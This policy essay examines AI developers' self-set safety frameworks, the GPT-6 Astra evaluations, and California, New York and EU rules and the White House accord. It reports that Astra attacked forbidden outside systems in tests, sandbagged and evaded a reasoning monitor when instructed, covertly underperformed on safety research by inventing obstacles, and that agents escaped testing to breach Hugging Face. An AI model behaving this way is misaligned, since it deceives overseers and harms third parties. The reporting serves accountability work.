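OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks. But Astra may have memorized some of the answers. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw and used that one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and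 it found two previously unreported flaws.

OpenAI's experts then gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating system and let it work without hints. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts realized this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary account in less than 12 hours.

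Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

OpenAI chose the stricter rating for Astra even though it could have used Irregular's findings to argue for a lower one. "Many hardened systems" has no fixed number, and the system card describes successful in-house attacks on only two such targets. The stricter rating had some commercial value because it showed security companies how capable Astra was, but it also delayed OpenAI's most important product and required expensive protections. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring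 increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20 percent.

Despite the Critical rating, OpenAI could still release Astra if it decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, company leaders decided that the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning.

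A mistaken pass would have been more profitable at this second stage, where the standard is also vaguer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse. OpenAI published some of its evidence. Without its other protections, Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would be weak protection on its own. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who tried 12 times would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds software that blocks harmful answers and restricts or bans suspicious accounts. Four private companies tried to get past the combined system and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.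 OpenAI has kept the full safeguards report internal, partly because it could help attackers.

### What the UK government's testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a much harder test of Astra's hacking ability on December 1. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last attempt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

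Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Even so, AISI, a government body with no product to sell, thought the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating.

AISI ran the test with Astra's cyber safeguards switched off, so the result is evidence only about what the model can do. AISI did not test whether the safeguards were good enough, which was the judgment that allowed the release. It also ran the test three months after Astra went on sale.

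An earlier AISI test, which OpenAI included in the system card, came closer to answering that question. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had built its own test of whether a model stuck on a hacking task would attack forbidden systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. AISI created a similar temptation with a difficult task and a simulated internet connection that seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

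Astra often suspected that the environment was fake, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behavior. The difference between the two tests still matters because OpenAI had built its test around a failure it already knew about, and a model that passed it could still fail in a situation someone else designed.

### Anthropic withdraws its guarantee

A developer can also change what counts as a pass. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. On February 24, 2026, it replaced that policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise.

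Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its models did so well on quick tests of biological knowledge that it could no longer argue the risk was low, but the tests did not show the risk was high either. Governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped. One company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that no one would benefit if the company stopped training models while competitors raced ahead.

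The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Time*'s *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the company still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the magazine he saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

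Whether Anthropic was right depends largely on what a pause by one company would achieve. If competitors would release equally dangerous models a few months later, the direct benefit would be small, and the most cautious developer would lose its influence. But a leading company that stopped work and explained why might persuade governments to act. Anthropic could also have made the argument about competitors in 2023. Its original promise was valuable because it applied even if others carried on, and Anthropic withdrew it as its models approached the levels where it might have had to stop. The public may learn more about the danger from the risk reports that replaced the promise, but they commit the company to less.

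On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level so that it no longer covered certain sophisticated insiders, such as employees with privileged access who might steal a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had put that level's protections in place. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that a company should not weaken a standard just before it has to meet it. Anthropic may have had good reasons to think the old standard was unrealistic, but given the timing, outsiders could not tell whether it changed the standard for those reasons or because it wanted to release the model.

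Companies also tighten their standards. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, and OpenAI had not rated it Critical, so the framework did not require the strictest safeguards during development. In August OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and announced that it would revise the framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the company's main security document. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

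Since 1975, financial SROs have needed the SEC's approval to change their rules. AI developers can change their safety frameworks without similar approval, although some laws now require them to disclose changes. As a result, when a company says its old rule was a mistake, outsiders have no independent judgment to rely on, even if the company is honest.

### Outside grades and late reports

Several outside groups grade the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to assess developers for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

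Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, which means much of the shortfall was in things that no developer was doing.

These grades are low partly because of the standard the graders chose. A framework written for AI may reasonably differ from one written for aircraft or nuclear plants, and the Future of Life Institute has a public position on how dangerous AI is. The grades are also mostly about policies and published information, so they are a more reliable measure of whether a company has promised the right things than of whether its latest model is safe.

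Publication dates are easier to check. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published its model card about three weeks later. That August, sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a commitment to openness it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card in August.

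When a report is late, customers start using a model before outsiders can check the tests for mistakes. GPT-4.1 shows a different weakness, because the company responsible for publishing the report also decides which models need one. The delays do not show that any of these models was dangerous, and a few examples cannot show how often companies publish late.

### How an honest test can miss a danger

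Testers acting in good faith may not try hard enough to find out what a model can do. Better instructions, more time or extra software can raise a model's score, so a low score shows only that the model failed under those test conditions. Anthropic disclosed in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best answers from a model.

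Safety training can make it harder to measure what a model knows, because a model that refuses to answer may look as if it does not know. In Astra's biology tests, OpenAI dealt with this by also calculating a score that counted every refusal as correct. The thresholds are based on how human experts performed.

| Test for the High threshold | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
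|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the third test, Astra's plain score was well below the threshold and its adjusted score was well above it. The adjusted score is probably too high, since Astra might have gotten some of the adjusted questions wrong, but the plain score could be far too low. OpenAI used the cautious reading and applied the safeguards for a High rating.

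Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. At a high reasoning setting, 41 percent of the model's samples mentioned that it might be in a test, and at the highest setting 51 percent did. Apollo saw little misbehavior but concluded that this was not substantial evidence either way, given how often the samples mentioned a possible test and how little time the testers had.

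A model that recognizes a test could deliberately do badly on it. OpenAI's researchers checked whether they would notice by telling Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent, a drop that could move a model from above a threshold to below it. When they also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions Astra had deliberately failed. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it cheats on its own. But OpenAI concluded that if the model did try to hide its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

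The hardest problem may be that nobody has agreed how to measure some thresholds. For biology, a model is Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human help. Nobody can safely test this directly, so OpenAI uses harmless substitutes, such as asking the model to predict how a mutation changes a human protein or how well bat coronaviruses enter cells. Astra scored 0.40 on the protein test, where the threshold was 0.60, and 0.45 on the coronavirus test, where the threshold was 0.75.

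How reassuring those gaps are depends on where OpenAI set the thresholds. It acknowledged that setting them was difficult for three of its four tests, and it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It is also unclear how well a protein prediction score reflects the ability to design a pathogen.

OpenAI was replacing two older biology tests when it graded Astra. A company could use such a change to drop a test that its model was about to fail, but Astra was far below the thresholds on both. One of the tests was flawed because a label in its software contained the words "single_true," which some versions of the model used to work out how many correct answers to expect.

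### What the companies have disclosed about themselves

Much of the evidence against self-grading comes from the companies' own reports. OpenAI disclosed the memorized answers in its hacking test, AISI's finding that Astra attacked outside targets, and the experiment in which its monitors missed deliberate failures. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary for the launch, also stated that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. A company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to include that on its launch page.

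OpenAI made its most unusual disclosure two months later. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. They then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as research to make AI safer and others as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety versions and about 16 percent in the others. GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap between the two versions.

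The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The behavior had grown stronger during training. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, and the company did not find its exact cause.

AISI had looked for something similar before the release. It found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research and very few refusals, though it warned that it had tested only a narrow range of behavior in simulations. OpenAI's staff, who had the advantage of working with the model every day, noticed a problem that a competent outside test had missed. Matching that would take an independent examiner much more time and access than AISI had. But the public learned of the problem only because OpenAI chose to investigate it and publish the result, and by then Astra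 had been on sale for two months.

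## Laws that hold AI developers to their own frameworks

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required large AI developers to write a safety framework, publish it, follow it and report on the results. A developer that breaks its own framework therefore breaks state law, though it still decides where to set the thresholds. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of this design, and the European Union uses a related version in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

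SB 53 holds an AI developer to a standard that the developer wrote and can change, whereas a futures exchange certifies that its contract meets a standard set by Congress.

California chose this design after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. He also convened a group of experts, whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to carry out. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53's approach "very light-touch" and its scope much narrower than SB 1047's. The legislature reasoned that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

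### What the three texts require

The table compares SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
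|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with revenue above $500 million that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk," which EU law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the framework must describe | Ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, security and internal use | The same ten topics, "in detail" | How the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, and which risks it accepts |
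| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff; an anonymous channel inside the company | No section on them | A confidential reporting tool run by the EU's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
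| Who enforces | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new office that receives reports | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, starts January 1, 2027 | Yes, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 |

In both states, smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties as larger ones, such as reporting incidents and not misleading the public about catastrophic risks. But only developers above the revenue threshold can be fined for violating those duties.

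The states define a reportable incident narrowly. The definition covers a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. It also covers death or injury caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, except in tests designed to provoke the deception. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody may therefore fall outside the definition.

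When developers do report, the public learns little, because both states exempt the reports from their public records laws. California will publish anonymized annual summaries starting in January 2027, and New York will start a year later.

New York weakened the penalties in its RAISE Act before the act took effect. The original version allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That text also created an office within the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. Large developers must file a statement with the office every two years and share the cost of running it. Brokers fund FINRA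 in a similar way, but this office is part of the government.

The EU Code is voluntary. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company that doesn't sign it can show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, the binding EU law behind the Code. The fines in the table are for breaking the AI Act. Signatories that report a serious incident must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

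### A threshold weakened before a release

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue has promised to apply its strongest safeguards to any model that solves at least 50 percent of a set of virology problems. A new model solves 58 percent. Adding the safeguards would delay the launch by a week, so managers raise the threshold to 65 percent in an internal file and launch on schedule. They leave the old framework on the company's website, and the launch report describes the model as below the threshold.

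In California, the developer could have broken three duties. It did not follow its published framework, and it misled readers about that in its launch report. Once 30 days have passed, it has also failed to publish the change and a justification for it. If a court counted three separate violations, the maximum fine would be $3 million, or 0.015 percent of the developer's annual revenue.

From January, New York could add a fine for the same three failures. If the court treated two of them as later violations, the maximum would be $7 million ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one), or 0.035 percent of revenue.

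Under the EU Code, the developer must give the AI Office its framework, send any update within five business days, and supply a report on the model by the time the model goes on sale. Hiding the new threshold would break these commitments. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show a breach of the AI Act itself, such as failing to properly reduce a systemic risk or giving false answers to a formal request. The maximum fine would be 3 percent of revenue, or $600 million.

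The developer earns about $385 million a week. If a week's delay cost it 1 percent of that, or $3.85 million, hiding the change would save it more than California's $3 million fine, even if the state were certain to find out. A $600 million fine would make the same deception unprofitable if the chance of detection were above about 0.6 percent. A company caught lying about safety could also lose customers and staff.

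The change would be difficult to detect in both states. Neither act gives officials the job of rerunning a developer's tests. The regular risk summaries that officials receive from developers cover models used inside the company, and in California the developer can set its own reasonable schedule for sending them. An employee is the most likely person to expose the change.

SB 53 gives strong protection to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. If the company punishes such an employee and she shows that her report contributed to its decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. An engineer in another department who saw the altered file would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The EU relies less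 on informers because its AI Office can demand documents and test the model itself.

The outcome is very different if the developer changes its threshold openly, because neither state sets a minimum. The developer could publish the 65 percent threshold with a justification and comply with its own weaker rule. It could even release the model before publishing the change. A company that changed its framework on June 1 and released the model on June 8 would have until July 1 to publish the change, as long as its launch report did not mislead anyone.

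Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. SB 53 now requires developers to publish a justification for any material change of this kind. The justification gives critics something specific to dispute, but no official has to find it convincing.

### The first allegation under SB 53

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI in September of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to assign every new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier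 for any of them.

OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. It called that framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. But the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so an assessment under it can't fully replace the missing one.

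The breach, if it is one, may be partly a matter of form, because OpenAI's published material on Astra included tests of whether the model would attack forbidden systems. Those tests are evidence about loss of control even without a tier. Still, SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and Midas could check this promise just by comparing public documents. At $1 million per violation, three missing assessments would expose OpenAI to a fine of up to $3 million. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December.

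### California sues under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

Much of the complaint nonetheless concerns broken promises. It alleges that OpenAI told the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, when it had removed safeguards during testing and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The attack on Hugging Face allegedly involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies." No court has ruled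 on these claims yet.

The older laws give the state remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta is asking the court for an injunction and an order to abate the alleged danger, while SB 53 provides only for fines of up to $1 million per violation. The older laws also don't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

The case also suggests that the state's reporting system may reveal little. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If SB 53 had clearly required reports of such incidents, OpenAI would have had to report each one to the state within 15 days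 of discovering it.

### The EU asks its first questions

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It can demand technical documents, evaluate models, order a company to fix problems and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office can also examine a model before release and restrict access to the European market.

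On August 24 the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties. Mätzler represents AI companies before the office and had found it very cooperative over the previous year. The requests showed that the office now expected companies to have their documents ready.

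The Commission became blunter in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall is the strongest measure available under the AI Act. Regnier did not announce that the Commission would use this power.

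The credibility of the threat depends partly on staffing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The office also needs to hear about problems early. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The office has since opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models.

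### The FTC and deceptive promises

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can pursue a company for breaking a safety promise even without a law about AI. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

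The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it normally has to show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and was important to their decisions. A safety framework can contain such claims. For example, a bank that buys an AI agent might well rely on the seller's promise to monitor the agent, and if that promise were false, it would be a fairly ordinary case of deception.

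This law would be harder to apply to a secretly weakened virology threshold. Few customers choose a model for its virology threshold, and the people most at risk may never have bought anything from the company. The FTC also can't usually fine a company for a first deception under its general power. It typically obtains an order against the company, then seeks fines if the company breaks it. The FTC's inquiry is not a finding that Anthropic or OpenAI misled anyone.

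### Do these laws reward vague promises?

A law that holds AI developers to their own frameworks can't enforce commitments those frameworks leave out. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said of SB 53, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Midas could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law because OpenAI had promised a numbered tier for each danger. A company that had promised only to "consider" loss of control would have been much harder to accuse, even if it had done less testing.

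Some evidence suggests that companies are promising less. Within eight weeks of SB 53 taking effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, but it gave other reasons, so the timing doesn't show that the law caused the change. OpenAI published its more specific tiers after the law was in force, which is evidence against companies promising less.

Both state acts limit vagueness somewhat by listing topics that a framework must address. A developer can describe its thresholds loosely, but it can't omit them. The ban on misleading statements also applies to a company with a vague framework, so it can't falsely tell the public that its model poses no catastrophic risk. Both states, however, excuse a false statement made reasonably and in good faith.

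EU law is stronger because the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risk whether or not they have promised to. The EU's Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) also specifies four risks that every signatory must assess, the same four that appear in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. A developer that writes specific commitments to satisfy Europe may therefore give California specific commitments to enforce. But the Code still allows loose drafting, since a passage quoted by METR (2025) calls for a "high-level description" of a company's processes and measures.

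California could deter more violations by raising its fines, but unless it also set minimum standards, developers would gain more from promising less. Suppose a precise promise gives the $20 billion developer a one-in-five chance of a violation each year. At $1 million per violation, the promise costs it an expected $200,000 a year, too little to make a company of that size rewrite its framework. At $600 million per violation, the expected cost is $120 million a year, and its lawyers would have a strong reason to delete the promise.

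New York may come closer to setting a minimum. Its act requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while SB 53 requires only a description. From January, the attorney general could argue that a vague framework is itself a violation, and the new office may be able to define by rule how much detail is enough.

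## The White House accord and auditors hired by the companies they audit

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which says each company will bring in an outside auditor to check its AI safety controls. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. The accord is not a law, and it lets each company choose and pay its own auditor. For decades, companies have chosen and paid their accountants, credit rating agencies and pollution auditors in the same way, and economists have studied how this affects the reports.

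### What the companies signed

The accord has four parts, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). First, each company promises to monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and is meant to stop models from breaking into computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

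Recent disclosures prompted the promise about break-ins. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, and that Anthropic alone had reported four cases.

One of the companies, Meta, drafted the agreement. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg circulated the text before the meeting, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the accord, but neither company signed.

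The accord sets no penalties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, but each company polices itself, and none can inspect or punish another. Trump's phrase would fairly describe an SRO such as FINRA, which can expel a broker.

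The FTC could still treat a signatory's broken public promise as deception, even if the company had hired no auditor. But Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that could pursue misuse of AI, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies were also already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

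### Deadlines without a standard

The accord had no timetable at first. The White House set up a task force to oversee it, which adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force's chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020. On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on the dates below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

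| Date | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies have no deadline for completing an audit, and the accord does not require them to publish the audit. The dates also allow an auditor to start work a month before the company has settled the standards for the audit, which the company will write itself.

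Even the auditor's task is unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working. In its December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House described the companies as hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety." These are different tasks, because a developer's controls can all work as designed while its model is dangerous in a way that nobody designed a control for. Similarly, Bear Stearns was meeting the SEC's capital requirements when it collapsed.

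Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or leave its most serious risks out of the audit. Customers might then mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but anyone can check her description against the accord's short text.

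### Early access for the government

The government could in principle test a model itself before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that on June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators 30 days of access to an advanced model before releasing it. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days.

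The order is voluntary, and the detailed framework behind it was secret as of September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of policy advocates, urged Trump to publish the framework. Without it, outsiders can't tell what officials test for or what they do when a model fails.

A month is long enough to be useful. The fastest successful attack in the British institute's hardest test of OpenAI's models took hours, though preparing such a test takes much longer. The Commerce Department has a centre for testing advanced AI, CAISSI (known as CAISI until this year), but the department answers to a president who promised on the day of the accord to "never stifle the growth" of the technology. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the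 accord, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation is a reason to want an auditor independent of both the company and the White House, though it doesn't show that anyone softened the accord in return.

### The same four parts in corporate accounting

The accord closely resembles the controls on financial reporting at American public companies. Congress strengthened those controls in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its false accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting.

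| Accord | Duty of a US public company |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Managers assess the controls on financial reporting every year. The chief executive and finance chief personally certify the accounts. |
| Internal team | The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function. |
| External auditor | The auditor must register with a public board, follow its standards and accept its inspections. It can't sell the same client many kinds of consulting, and its lead partner must change every five years. |
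| Board committee | Every member must be independent of management. The committee hires, pays and oversees the auditor, and receives employees' complaints about accounting. |

The accord's main omission is legal consequences. An executive who willfully certifies a false financial report faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine, and misleading the auditor is also illegal. Under the accord, no executive has to certify anything, and a developer could withhold a bad test result from its auditor without breaking the agreement. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would cover some of what the developer told the public, but its fines are small for companies this large.

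Investors can also read the auditor's opinion, and the auditor judges the accounts by accounting rules that the company did not write.

Before 2002, large accounting firms policed each other by reviewing one another's quality controls under a program run by their professional association. Deloitte reviewed Andersen and gave it a clean report around the time Enron went bankrupt. The 2002 act replaced this system for public-company audits with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that works under the SEC. But companies still pay their auditors, so the act left the basic conflict of interest in place.

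### A trial of auditor pay in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose its own auditor and pay it directly. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

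Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so a factory could not offer more money for a better result. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the factories during unannounced visits, which the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

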